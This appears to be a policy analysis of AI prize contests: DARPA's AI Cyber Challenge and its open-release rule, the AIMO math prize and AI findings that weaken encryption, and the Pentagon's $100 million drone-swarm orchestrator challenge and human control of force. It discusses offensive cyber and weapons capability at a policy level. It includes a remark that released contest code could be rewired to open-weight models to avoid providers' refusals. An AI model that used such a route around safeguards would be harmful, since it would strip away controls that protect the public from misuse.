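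Some of the 27 issues did not need a report or a repair. The maintainers of Apache POI, which reads Microsoft Office files, warn users to expect errors of any kind when the software processes a document, so they don't treat such errors as security flaws. OSS-Fuzz, Google's free testing service for open-source projects, had already found one of the issues.

In other cases a project had fixed the flaw before the report arrived. Woeste thinks this happened because contest teams had given projects their harnesses, small test programs that feed input to part of the software, before Ada Logics had finished its checks, and the projects' own testing then found the same flaws. The early fixes were welcome, but if the harnesses were public, attackers could have run them too. A sponsor can avoid this risk by holding back new harnesses until maintainers have had time to respond.

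The release schedule created a similar problem. Four finalists published their systems on August 8, 2025, while DARPA was still disclosing the real flaws. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* scheduled the release of the contest data for October, once maintainers had received their reports. The delay kept the list of flaws private, but someone with enough computing power could have rediscovered some of the flaws by running the published systems.

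### The $1.4 million for wider use

After the final, DARPA and ARPA-H set aside another $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on software that matters to critical infrastructure, such as hospitals and power plants. Each team could earn up to $10,000 per project and $200,000 in total. Cybersecurity Dive reported in May 2026 that the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects by the time this phase ended in March. The projects included Android, Linux and the database Redis. DARPA reviewed the teams' proposals and tracked how the teams worked with maintainers.

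The government paid out only $830,000. Much of the work was on open-source software that infrastructure companies also use, but few of those companies adopted the systems directly. Theori had signed agreements with fewer than five. Its researcher Tyler Nighswander said some organizations didn't see how the tools would work in their environments, thought their own security staff were sufficient, or couldn't get permission. Trail of Bits had more success through a partnership with the Department of Health and Human Services to look for flaws in medical devices.

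### The rule that finalists publish their systems

To accept a semifinal prize and compete in the final, a team had to agree to publish its contest system under a license approved by the Open Source Initiative. Such licenses let anyone use software for any purpose, so the release could not carry conditions on use. The requirement covered both the code and the weights of custom models (the numbers a model learns in training). Teams did not have to publish their training data, but the organizers had to have access to it.

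The rule applied only to the version a team entered in the contest. Theori went on to sell a commercial system called Xint. The Cyber Grand Challenge had let teams keep all their code secret.

One argument for the rule is that it gives good tools to defenders who lack them. Volunteers maintain much of the open-source software that companies and governments depend on. Few of these volunteers could pay for a system like Atlantis, while a well-funded attacker could build one without DARPA's help. Maintainers can also use such systems to check changes before release, so that some flaws never reach the public. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their findings could help people build malicious tools, but argue that systems that also repair software help defenders more than attackers, as OSS-Fuzz has.

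On the other side, an attacker needs only one unpatched flaw, while a maintainer has to check a reported flaw, write a good patch and release it, and users then have to install it. Infrastructure operators often run customized equipment that is hard or impossible to patch. Free tools might therefore expose flaws in that equipment faster than anyone could repair them. Much of the disagreement is about how quickly repairs reach the computers that need them, which the contest did not measure.

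At first, outsiders of any kind had trouble using the published systems. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than six months after the final, all seven remained "largely unusable outside their original teams." The teams had designed them for a contest cloud that DARPA had since shut down, and Atlantis needed more than 20 virtual machines. Four teams had added versions or instructions for local use, but nobody could easily combine one system's fuzzer with another's patcher.

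Chin and colleagues, who include members of Team Atlanta, built a common framework that runs on local computers. They moved Atlantis to it and found ten previously unknown flaws, three of them serious, in eight projects. OpenSSF now hosts the framework, which can search more than 1,000 projects already set up for OSS-Fuzz. The work makes the systems more useful to maintainers, but it also removes the obstacles that would have slowed an attacker.

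There is good evidence that the systems have helped defenders. By Woeste's count, Team Atlanta used the framework to find 25 flaws in 16 projects, nine of which maintainers had fixed. FuzzingBrain, which came fourth, found 62 flaws in 26 projects, and maintainers confirmed 43 and patched 36. The team 42-b3yond-6ug found 22 more, including 12 in the Linux kernel and related software. Some of these flaws may also be among the 83 from the paid phase, so the totals can't simply be added together.

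This is weaker evidence for the publication rule itself, because the teams that built the systems made most of these discoveries and could have done so without publishing anything. The best test would be to count the flaws that maintainers and other outsiders have found and fixed with the published code. OpenSSF's involvement suggests that outsiders may use the code more. Publication has already helped researchers, since it let Zhang and colleagues study all seven systems.

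There is less evidence about attackers' use of these tools. Nick Reese, a former technology policy official at the Department of Homeland Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that the same kinds of tools could give attackers an advantage. He was giving a general warning and did not describe an attack that used a contest system. As with flaws from Pwn2Own and the Tianfu Cup, outsiders would often be unable to trace an attack to the contest, while teams have an incentive to publicize their defensive successes.

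### The contrast with Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic took a much more restrictive approach with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release publicly because of its hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave the model to selected organizations so they could secure their own software.

In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. It was less sure of the practical gain in finding flaws. Entrants in DARPA's contest only had to make programs crash, whereas Anthropic was restricting a system that was much better at the next step of an attack, exploiting the flaws.

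Project Glasswing gave selected defenders a head start and let Anthropic refuse or withdraw access. But Anthropic decided who counted as a defender, and maintainers outside the program had to wait. DARPA's rule gave everyone the code at the same time, and nobody can take it back. The defenders' head start under Glasswing was short. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

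The contest systems were less open in practice than their licenses suggest. Most of their language model work ran on commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which the teams could not publish. Those companies can still refuse dangerous requests or close an account, so they keep some control over how the released systems are used. A user can avoid that control by altering the code to call a model with open weights, which anyone can run. Connecting the published code to a stronger model may also make it more capable without any further work by the teams.

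Several finalists were unimpressed by Mythos. Nighswander called it "very cool" but said people in the field had been familiar with such capabilities for some time. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits warned that a company might spend $50,000 or more on Claude and get only minor findings. The finalists' systems may well be cheaper to run, but these criticisms come from competitors.

### Whether the contest drove later progress

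General progress in language models probably explains more of the later improvement in finding flaws than the contest does. The best evidence from the final comes from Zhang and colleagues' tests of Anthropic's Claude Code with a model released in February 2025. Given proofs of the 63 planted flaws, it correctly patched 33 for about $120 in total. Although this was easier than the contest, where systems had to find the flaws and manage their own work for six days, it shows that an ordinary product could do about half of the repairs without any of the finalists' methods.

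General-purpose agents soon found serious flaws in harder targets. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026) tested agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on known flaws in browser software. The agents also found two previously unknown flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The researchers developed one of them into an attack that could run any code they chose, and Google's reward program paid $20,000 for it.

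By September 2026, language models could find unknown flaws in the Windows kernel from its compiled code. The contest had covered only source code, which is easier to read. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) reports 146 distinct new flaws from two experiments, but in the main experiment the models found only 58 of 228 flaws that Microsoft had fixed that year.

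The contest may have contributed to this progress. One of DARPA's stated aims was to adapt general AI models to security work, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave the teams technical support and free use of their models. The companies could learn from how the teams used them, and the published code and results were available to every developer. But the companies already had strong commercial reasons to make their models better at programming, and skill at reading and debugging code also helps in finding flaws.

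DARPA's contribution is easier to see in the work that follows discovery. The teams had to confirm each flaw, test a patch and link the two, and the scoring rewarded this work, with up to three times as many points for a patch as for proving a flaw. Carney, the DARPA manager in charge of the contest, said infrastructure organizations were especially interested in the systems' ability to check patches. Companies would probably have built such tools eventually, but a model developer that wants to demonstrate hacking skill has less reason to work on repair than the competing teams did.

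## The AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize and open release

The AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize, or AIMO Prize, is a private contest that XTX Markets, a trading firm, set up in 2023 with a $10 million fund. It is the main prize for mathematical reasoning in AI. XTX requires winners to publish their systems, as DARPA did in the AI Cyber Challenge, and a government could copy its release terms. Publishing AI systems built for mathematics looked almost harmless until 2026, when AI models began to find weaknesses in the mathematics behind encryption.

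DARPA funds AI for mathematics mainly through contracts, under its Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath) program. In its call for proposals, DARPA asked for ways to "dramatically increase the rate of progress in mathematics" and excluded work that would bring only gradual improvement. It chose 13 teams for the first group, according to NYU, which has one of them. UCLA has a $5 million contract, equal to the AIMO Prize's largest award. The teams are building AI that can break a hard theorem into smaller steps and translate human proofs into a form a computer can check.

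The expMath program also supported the Caltech Mathathon (2026), a contest whose organizers planned to give a hundred teams 40 hours in October to work on open problems with leading AI models. They planned to award some prizes at the event and a second round later, after mathematicians had time to check the results.

An agency that hires teams under contract can negotiate with each one about what to publish, but a prize sponsor has to decide this before it knows who will win or what they will find.

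### What entrants must do and publish

According to XTX Markets' *$10mn AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize Launches*, the $5 million grand prize goes to the first publicly shared model that enters an approved competition and performs at the gold-medal standard of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for high-school students. The other $5 million is for progress prizes.

The progress prizes run on Kaggle, a website for data science contests. Entrants submit a program, and Kaggle runs it on 50 problems they have not seen. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026), an entrant's account, reports that each program in the third contest had five hours on a single H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, and could not call any outside AI service.

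Every answer is a whole number, so a computer can mark it. If the natural answer is a fraction, the problem asks for a whole number made from it. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a problem about the length of a line in a triangle. The length is a fraction m/n in lowest terms, and the answer is m + n.

The programs must run offline to keep the competition fair. This keeps the problems secret and stops entrants from passing them to a commercial model. Although the rule takes the form of a containment condition, it does little for safety, because a program that solves geometry problems for five hours poses no danger.

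Teams in the first contest had to publish their code, method, data and model parameters to be eligible for a prize, according to XTX Markets. This requirement was broader than the AI Cyber Challenge's, which let teams keep their training data private. XTX's summary of its rules includes no exception for dangerous findings.

The first contest had a prize pool of $1.048 million. The top five teams could share $253,952 of it, and the rest was for the first team to score at least 47 out of 50 on both the public and the private leaderboard. If no team did, that part rolled over to the next contest.

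The grand prize has stricter judging. According to rules quoted by users of a mathematics forum (Zulip Chat Archive, 2023), a system gets the problems in the same form as the students and must write human-readable proofs, which experts then grade.

### Three contests and no grand prize

Team Numina won the first contest in July 2024, ahead of 1,160 other teams, and received $131,072, according to PR Newswire's *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina* (2024). Its system made 48 attempts at each of the 50 problems, chose the most common answer, and got 29 right.

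According to Nvidia's own account, *Math Test?*, a team from the company won the second contest in 2025 with 34 correct answers and received $262,144. The team had trained its own model on about 540,000 problems and taught it to compare possible solutions and choose the best.

In the third contest, entrants using models that anyone could download had scored 38 out of 50 by December 1, 2025. First place was worth about $270,000 and a score of 47 was worth $1,589,248, according to a forum post by Deleted User 968128 (2025), *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund*. By April 2026 the top score on the leaderboard was 46, one point short of the larger prize.

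The final scoring may have changed that. *Fields Model Day with AIMO Winners and Organisers* (2026), an announcement by Japan's National Institute of Informatics, reports that the AIMO Prize awarded over $2.5 million in 2026. That total includes some side prizes but would be hard to reach without the payment for a score of 47. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that anyone had won the grand prize.

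Nitarach's experiments help explain why scores rose. Like many entrants, Nitarach had a model try each problem several times and vote on the answer. Voting works best when the attempts make different mistakes. If N attempts have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth only this many independent votes:

effective votes = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Nitarach therefore told the model to use different strategies on different attempts, such as working backwards or starting with small cases. In more than 23 experiments, no such change reliably helped. The attempts already differed enough, and the extra strategies were weaker than the original one.

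The choice of model made a much larger difference. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download, averaged 39.3 over 21 runs, and a smaller model from the same family averaged 31 with the same number of attempts. Without further training, the larger model scored higher than Nvidia's specially trained system had a year earlier, although the problems were new and the hardware was different. Much of the rise in scores therefore came from a company that was not competing for the prize.

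### Whether the prize moved the frontier

The largest AI companies stayed ahead of the contest throughout.

| | AIMO contests | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Numina scores 29 out of 50 | Google DeepMind's systems finish one point below gold at the IMO |
| 2025 | Nvidia's team scores 34 out of 50 | Google and OpenAI reach the gold-medal score at the IMO |
| 2026 | The top score in April is 46 out of 50 | OpenAI settles research problems that had been open for decades, and Nvidia's open system reaches the gold-medal score at the IMO |

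Google and OpenAI were the first to reach the IMO's gold-medal threshold with AI, according to Reuters' *Google clinches milestone gold at global math competition, while OpenAI also claims* (2025). Official IMO graders marked Google's answers, as the software developer Simon Willison noted, while OpenAI worked outside the official event. A general-purpose OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42, according to OpenAI's *first proof submissions*. Neither company published its model's parameters, so neither could have won the AIMO grand prize. Nitarach recounts that an OpenAI model also solved all 50 problems from the second AIMO contest when it had enough computing power, while the best system under the contest's limits solved 34.

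By 2026 the leading companies had moved on to unsolved problems. The Caltech Mathathon's organizers list two OpenAI results from that year. In May OpenAI's AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane. In August it constructed the first explicit non-sofic group, an algebraic object that mathematicians had sought for 27 years. An olympiad prize could hardly have motivated this work, and the companies had strong commercial reasons to do it.

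There is a stronger case that the prize spread the skill. Participation grew from 1,161 teams in 2024 to more than 4,000 in 2026, and the computing limits favored systems that ordinary researchers could afford to run. Nvidia also used what it learned from the contest in models it later released.

Igor Gitman, a member of Nvidia's winning team in 2025, also helped develop the system described in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026). The system officially took part in the 2026 IMO and scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal cutoff. For each problem, it first made 384 attempts at a proof. Its models then judged each proof 16 times and accepted it only if every judgment gave full marks. If no proof passed, the system revised the best ones for up to eight rounds.

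Nvidia published the parameters, training data and code, so openly released AI had reached the gold-medal standard a year after Google and OpenAI did. But Nvidia did this outside the AIMO contests, and much of the training data came from a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Nvidia also sells the chips needed to run such models, so it has a reason to publish models even without a prize.

The system also used a lot of compute, about 4,800 chip-hours on six problems, or 800 per problem. An AIMO entrant in 2026 had five chip-hours for 50 problems, or 0.1 per problem. Writing full proofs is harder than finding a number, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Cline's *deepseek wins imo gold on 12 cents* (2026) reports that, outside the contest, a DeepSeek model with open weights also scored 30 on the 2026 problems, for 12 cents. Cline sells AI coding tools and ran this test itself,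 so the score is less certain than Nvidia's official one.

The prize probably did little to advance the most capable AI systems. It made open systems somewhat better and gave more people experience with them, but companies that publish strong models for their own reasons did more to spread AI's mathematical capabilities.

Open release has also helped people who study whether AI reasoning is reliable. A right answer doesn't prove that the reasoning was sound. In Nvidia's IMO run, the models that checked the proofs overestimated the total score by about two points, entirely on two problems that the official graders gave one point each. Štefánik and colleagues found that even leading models could fail when someone changed the details of a problem they had solved.

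Their contest, an offshoot of the AIMO Prize, asks entrants to predict such failures from a model's internal workings. It uses top systems from the third AIMO contest. In early tests on one model, two simple methods were right about 58 and 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Outside researchers need access to a model's parameters to do this work.

In June 2026, the organizers announced a contest with a stricter openness requirement (AIMO Prize, 2026). It allows only three families of fully open models, whose developers publish the training data and code as well as the parameters. Experts grade the proofs.

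### Why mathematical skill bears on encryption

Encryption depends on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. A computer can multiply 53 by 61 at once to get 3,233, but to recover the two factors from 3,233, it has to search for them. That search is easy for a number this small. When the factors are primes hundreds of digits long, no publicly known method can find them on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time. RSA, a widely used form of encryption, relies on this difficulty. Other systems rely on similar problems about elliptic curves, which are a kind of equation.

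Nobody has proved that these problems are as hard as they look. People trust them because many skilled mathematicians have tried to find a shortcut and failed. A new shortcut could let an attacker read secret messages or forge digital signatures even if the software had no flaws.

A mathematical weakness is also harder to repair than a software flaw. A vendor can often fix a software flaw with a small update, but if the mathematics behind an encryption method is weak, everyone who uses it may have to switch to a different one. Anyone who recorded encrypted messages before the switch might still be able to read them.

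Many organizations had already begun switching to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on mathematical problems that should be hard even for future quantum computers. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), saw this as an ideal time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because people could still test the new cryptography before depending on it.

### Results that companies published in 2026

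Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks that researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One seriously weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures. The other improves on earlier attacks against a version of the AES cipher that scrambles data in fewer rounds than the full cipher. Anthropic published both because neither affected any system in use.

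Publication let outsiders check the work, which is easier for some attacks than for others. Green explained in Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that the HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. A claim that an attack is somewhat faster than earlier ones is harder to confirm. A computer-checked proof can help, but experts still have to check that it proves the right statement.

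In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption in theoretical computer science. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n yes-or-no variables can be set to satisfy every condition in a list. Each condition involves up to three of the variables. There are 2ⁿ possible settings, and the hypothesis held that the worst-case solving time must grow exponentially with n. Anthropic's paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, gives a method whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n.

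This result is related to encryption, because an attacker can restate the search for a secret key as a 3-SAT puzzle. But it describes how the running time grows as puzzles become very large, so a method can be faster in this sense and still be far too slow to find a real key. Publication also brought clear benefits. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

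### The findings that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced a more dangerous discovery in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the federal post-quantum standards. They did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

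If a government prize for new mathematical results with AI had used the AIMO release term and been awarded for one of these findings, the winner would have had to publish the method, code, model parameters and training data to collect the money. The method would have explained the attack to everyone, and the code might have let people run it without understanding it. The parameters would have let anyone search for further weaknesses, and the training data would have helped others build similar models. Anthropic and OpenAI instead restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their strongest models.

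The winner could have turned down the prize, but a rival that found the same weakness and published it would then have collected the money, so the rule would have worked against the more careful team.

A short delay, such as Pwn2Own's 90 days, would not have solved the problem. Even after bringing the date forward from several years away, Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, with critical systems done sooner. Organizations with less money and expertise will probably need longer.

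Withholding the findings also has drawbacks, because outsiders cannot check them or work out which systems to replace first. The US government's warnings were hard to interpret. On December 2, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal bodies said that there was no immediate and widespread threat. In its own notice that day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information," according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

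Secrecy may not last, either. The two companies made their discoveries separately within months of each other, though they did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses. They also pointed out that labs outside the United States are doing such research. Rivals now know from the announcement that there is something to find, much as China learned from DARPA's 2016 contest that machines could attack and repair software. Withholding the methods therefore gives defenders an unknown amount of extra time.

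That time is still useful when a finding affects systems in use. The 3-SAT and HAWK results were just as mathematical as the December findings, but publishing them gave attackers little they could use right away. A sponsor could therefore keep publication as the default and make an exception for results that endanger working systems.

The answers in an AIMO contest pose no such danger, because the organizers already know them. The published models are the greater concern. Anthropic and OpenAI test their models' cryptographic skills before release, but XTX's summary of its rules mentions no such test for winning entries. There is no evidence that any published AIMO system can find serious weaknesses in encryption, and the companies used much stronger models. But at the IMO, an open system matched the leading companies' gold-medal standard within a year. If open models catch up in cryptography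 at a similar speed, a publication rule from 2023 could soon apply to a model that can break encryption.

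## The Pentagon's drone swarm prize of 2026

On January 13, 2026, the Pentagon opened a prize challenge for software, called Orchestrator, that lets one person command many drones by voice or text. The awards can total $100 million, more than three times the prize money in the AI Cyber Challenge. The sponsors wanted a tool for combat, whereas entrants in the earlier contests built things that someone might later use to do harm. The main safety question is therefore how much control people keep over what the drones do, especially what they attack.

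The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) and the Navy sponsor the contest, according to DIU's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026). DIU brings commercial technology companies into military work, and DAWG is part of US Special Operations Command. DAWG took over from Replicator, a program to buy thousands of autonomous drones quickly, which had missed an important delivery goal, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026).

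### What the software has to do

Most military drones need at least one trained person to steer them by remote control. The orchestrator would sit between a commander and a group of aircraft, boats and ground vehicles. It has to turn speech or text into a precise command, work out a plan, divide the plan among the vehicles and revise it as new information arrives. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) quotes DIU's examples of orders, which include putting five craft into a formation, and holding position and saving battery power unless a threat crosses a certain line. The second order is much harder to carry out safely, because the software may have to decide what counts as a threat.

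DIU asked for software only. The software must work with existing vehicles after minimal changes and keep working without GPS or cloud computing, according to NextGenDefense.

The military was already working on swarms. The Navy had tested groups of boats and aircraft for more than a decade, though with simple or choreographed maneuvers. On January 8, five days before the prize announcement, the Pentagon ran the first experiment in Swarm Forge, a separate project. One drone led three expendable ones, which struck three simulated tanks at almost the same time. Auterion, the software contractor, told Breaking Defense that a single person had chosen the targets and left the details to the AI. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* (2026) reported that the Pentagon later invited companies to join Swarm Forge.

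The Pentagon was working on drone swarms before the prize. The prize may have sped up work on plain-language controls, and it drew in companies known for chatbots rather than weapons.

### From the first sprint to "launch to termination"

DIU divided the contest into increasingly difficult rounds, which it called sprints. Companies had 12 days to apply. DIU would choose entrants only once, before the first sprint, and those it chose had to be ready to begin testing within ten days. It would drop any company that failed a sprint.

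Manson reported in *SpaceX to compete in Pentagon contest for autonomous drone tech* (Bloomberg, February 2026) that the contest would last six months and have five phases. DIU's announcement does not list the phases, and only an outline is public. The first phase covers only software, and later ones use real vehicles. Later goals include "target-related awareness and sharing" and, at the end, "launch to termination," according to a Pentagon description.

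It is not entirely clear what the Pentagon meant by "termination", the final stage. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* interpreted it as engagement, meaning an attack on a target, but it could also mean the end of a flight. For an expendable drone that destroys itself when it hits a target, these are the same event. Either way, the sponsors expected to use the software with weapons. Michael Dodd, DIU's acting deputy director, said in the announcement that it would "directly impact the lethality and effectiveness" of the military's autonomous vehicles.

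DIU selected a few companies before any had demonstrated a result, which made the contest closer to a contract than DARPA's vehicle races were. Selection also gave DIU more power over entrants than the sponsor of an open contest has, because DIU could have rejected any company that refused a safety condition.

### What the published terms require

Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, the head of DAWG, made the strongest public commitment to human control. In the announcement, he called the human "the ethical decision maker," who must always clearly understand what the system is doing and why. But a commander can understand an attack without having approved it, and the announcement does not require a person to approve each strike. It also does not limit the targets or the weapons.

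DIU's detailed guidance to companies was more specific about lost connections. The software must show operators realistically which vehicles they can reach and what those vehicles are doing on their own, "preventing false assumptions of control." This is useful because a commander who wrongly believes that an order to stop has arrived may not warn troops or civilians nearby. According to NextGenDefense, the drones must also stay within limits set by the operator. AI Spectrum India reported that the software must keep logs for oversight. Logs could help only after harm has occurred, by letting investigators tell whether a person gave a bad order or the software misread a good one.

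These requirements would work as scoring conditions if DIU eliminated companies that didn't meet them. But the announcement gives no pass marks, so outsiders can't tell whether a fast swarm with poor warnings would advance.

The remote stop switch, which was the main protection at DARPA's vehicle races, also fails when a drone loses its connection. A company could program its drones to land whenever they lose contact, but then an enemy could defeat the whole swarm by jamming its radios. As a compromise, drones that lose contact could keep flying but attack only targets that a person had already approved. That would still put civilians at risk if they moved close to an approved target after the connection failed.

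The public terms on testing mostly cover performance. Emil Michael, DIU's acting director, said companies would work beside military operators and prove their software "in an operational environment." Working with operators should reveal confusing controls and misunderstood orders, but it is less likely to reveal rare failures, particularly in a six-month contest.

Another Pentagon prize from 2026, the Drone Dominance Program, deals with weapons safety more explicitly. It sought warheads for small drones and the devices that keep those warheads from exploding too early. In the terms, the government offered to help the selected companies through a weapons safety review but warned that this did not guarantee approval. Such a review mainly protects the people who handle a warhead and wouldn't settle who chooses the target. Still, the program shows that the Pentagon can include a safety review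 in a prize challenge.

### Whether Directive 3000.09 covers a prize prototype

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It does not require a person to approve every attack. Defense One made the same distinction when it described the contest's aim as putting drones under a human, "or at least" under human judgment.

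The directive covers the design, development and testing of weapons as well as their use, and has no exception for prizes, so it should cover a weapon prototype that a company builds for one. But it applies only to weapon systems. Software that assigns targets to armed drones would almost certainly count as part of a weapon system, but software that steers unarmed boats in an early sprint might not.

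The directive's strictest safeguard requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. If a person selects the targets, as Auterion said happened in the Swarm Forge experiment, the weapon counts as semi-autonomous and normally needs no senior review. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

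Another gap is that the Pentagon could argue that a prize prototype comes before formal development, and so delay the first review until it offers the winner a contract. By then the company would have made most of its basic design choices, and the military would have seen the system work and might be impatient to have it. DIU did not mention the directive in its announcement, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon reviewed any entry. Most likely, the rule on human judgment applied to the later sprints, but the contest could finish without a senior review.

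A sponsor could close this gap by requiring the review before the first sprint that involves targets.

### The limits that companies set

The companies set the clearest limits on what AI could do in the contest. Almost everything known about these limits comes from Bloomberg, which relied largely on unnamed sources. Other outlets mostly repeated its reports, so their agreement adds little confirmation.

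| Company | Reported part in the contest | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Translates orders in two selected bids led by other companies | A bid document and unnamed people; OpenAI confirmed that two bids included its technology |
| Google | Withdrew on February 11 after its entry succeeded | Unnamed people and internal records; Google gave a different account |
| Anthropic | Proposed to translate orders and coordinate drones, but was not selected | Unnamed people; Anthropic declined to comment |
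| SpaceX and xAI | Work on the whole project | Unnamed people; the companies did not respond |

**OpenAI.** Applied Intuition, a defense contractor that makes autonomous vehicles, led one of the two bids. Its bid document limited OpenAI's technology to "mission control," which turns a commander's instructions into digital ones. It would not operate the swarm, connect to weapons or have authority over targets. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) also reported these exclusions, citing two unnamed people.

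An OpenAI spokesperson said that the bids included the company's open-source technology and that OpenAI would make sure any use followed its policies. That could be hard if the spokesperson meant open-weight models, because OpenAI could neither see how a contractor used them nor cut off access.

Some defense officials wanted a similar limit. They told Bloomberg anonymously that generative AI should only translate orders, not control how drones behave. Language models sometimes produce false statements that look reliable, and such a mistake could be deadly in a weapon.

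A translation error could make the drones do the wrong thing even if every other part of the system worked perfectly. For example, a model might drop the condition from an order to wait unless a threat crosses a line. Limiting the model to translation is safest for simple orders such as "left." For complicated orders, the software could show the operator its version and wait for confirmation, but a commander under attack may not have time for this.

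*Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, a Bloomberg story reprinted by UAS Vision, reports that Google withdrew after an internal ethics review. Records seen by Bloomberg mentioned the review but gave a lack of "resourcing" as the official reason. Some employees who had worked on the entry were disappointed. A Google spokesperson said the company had "decided not to pursue a bid" to focus on other work, and did not answer questions about the review. That statement is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's report that Google had already submitted a successful proposal. The records are good evidence that a review took place, but they don't prove that ethics was the deciding reason.

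Anthropic applied while it was arguing with the Pentagon over the terms for military use of its models. It refused to allow their use in fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. NDTV's *Anthropic Made Pitch In Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud*, another Bloomberg reprint, cites an unnamed person who said the company did not consider its proposal a prohibited use, because a person could still monitor the swarm and stop it. That might not be possible if the swarm lost its radio connection.

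Under Anthropic's proposal, Claude would translate orders and help coordinate the fleet, a larger role than the one reported for OpenAI. It would not choose targets or make decisions about weapons. Anthropic also proposed joint research with the Pentagon on developing and evaluating autonomous weapons safely.

Bloomberg could not find out why the Pentagon turned Anthropic down. In late February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to bar its contractors from doing business with the company. The Pentagon had already picked the entrants by then, so the order cannot have caused the rejection, though the dispute behind the order might have.

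Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, and its AI subsidiary, xAI, were expected to work together on every part of the project. Musk had previously supported a ban on offensive autonomous weapons that operate beyond meaningful human control, and had signed a 2015 open letter warning about autonomous weapons. No limits on the companies' work in the contest are publicly known, though they may have agreed on some in private.

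### Whether the companies' limits reduce risk

Google's withdrawal probably affected who took part more than what the Pentagon could get, because several capable entrants remained and many language models can turn spoken orders into structured commands. Google had also given up Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyze drone video, in 2018 after about 4,000 employees protested. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* reports that Palantir, a data analysis company, took over that work. Palantir was also among the companies picked for the swarm contest.

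Google still allowed military use of its models. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use them on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose." The agreement includes a statement that the models should not be used for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The Next Web described this wording as advisory and noted that Google cannot see what users do on networks cut off from the internet.

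OpenAI's limit could do more good than a withdrawal, because it affects how a team designs its system. If a language model only translates orders, it can't choose a target by mistake. But in the later phases, some other part of the system has to handle targets, and OpenAI's limit doesn't apply to that part. The finished swarm could be as autonomous as one built without the limit. It would be safer only if Applied Intuition or another partner used more predictable software to handle targets, or left the choice to a person.

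Limits can increase risk if they leave the work to less careful companies. The contest is weak evidence of this. The Pentagon did not select Anthropic's bid, which included safety research, and it accepted one from SpaceX and xAI with no known limits. But nobody has shown that DIU preferred companies without limits, and it also selected two bids that used OpenAI's technology.

The military's attitude matters more than any company's policy. Emil Michael, who helped launch the prize, told Pirate Wires that he had started renegotiating the Pentagon's contracts with all its AI providers to remove usage terms he considered unreasonable. For example, he said that planning a strike with Claude would break Anthropic's terms. The Pentagon maintained that it could use commercial AI however it liked within US law, The Decoder reported. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, signed in February, requires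 "human responsibility for the use of force," in the words of its chief executive, Sam Altman. This is weaker than requiring human control, since a commander can be responsible for an attack that nobody approved in advance.

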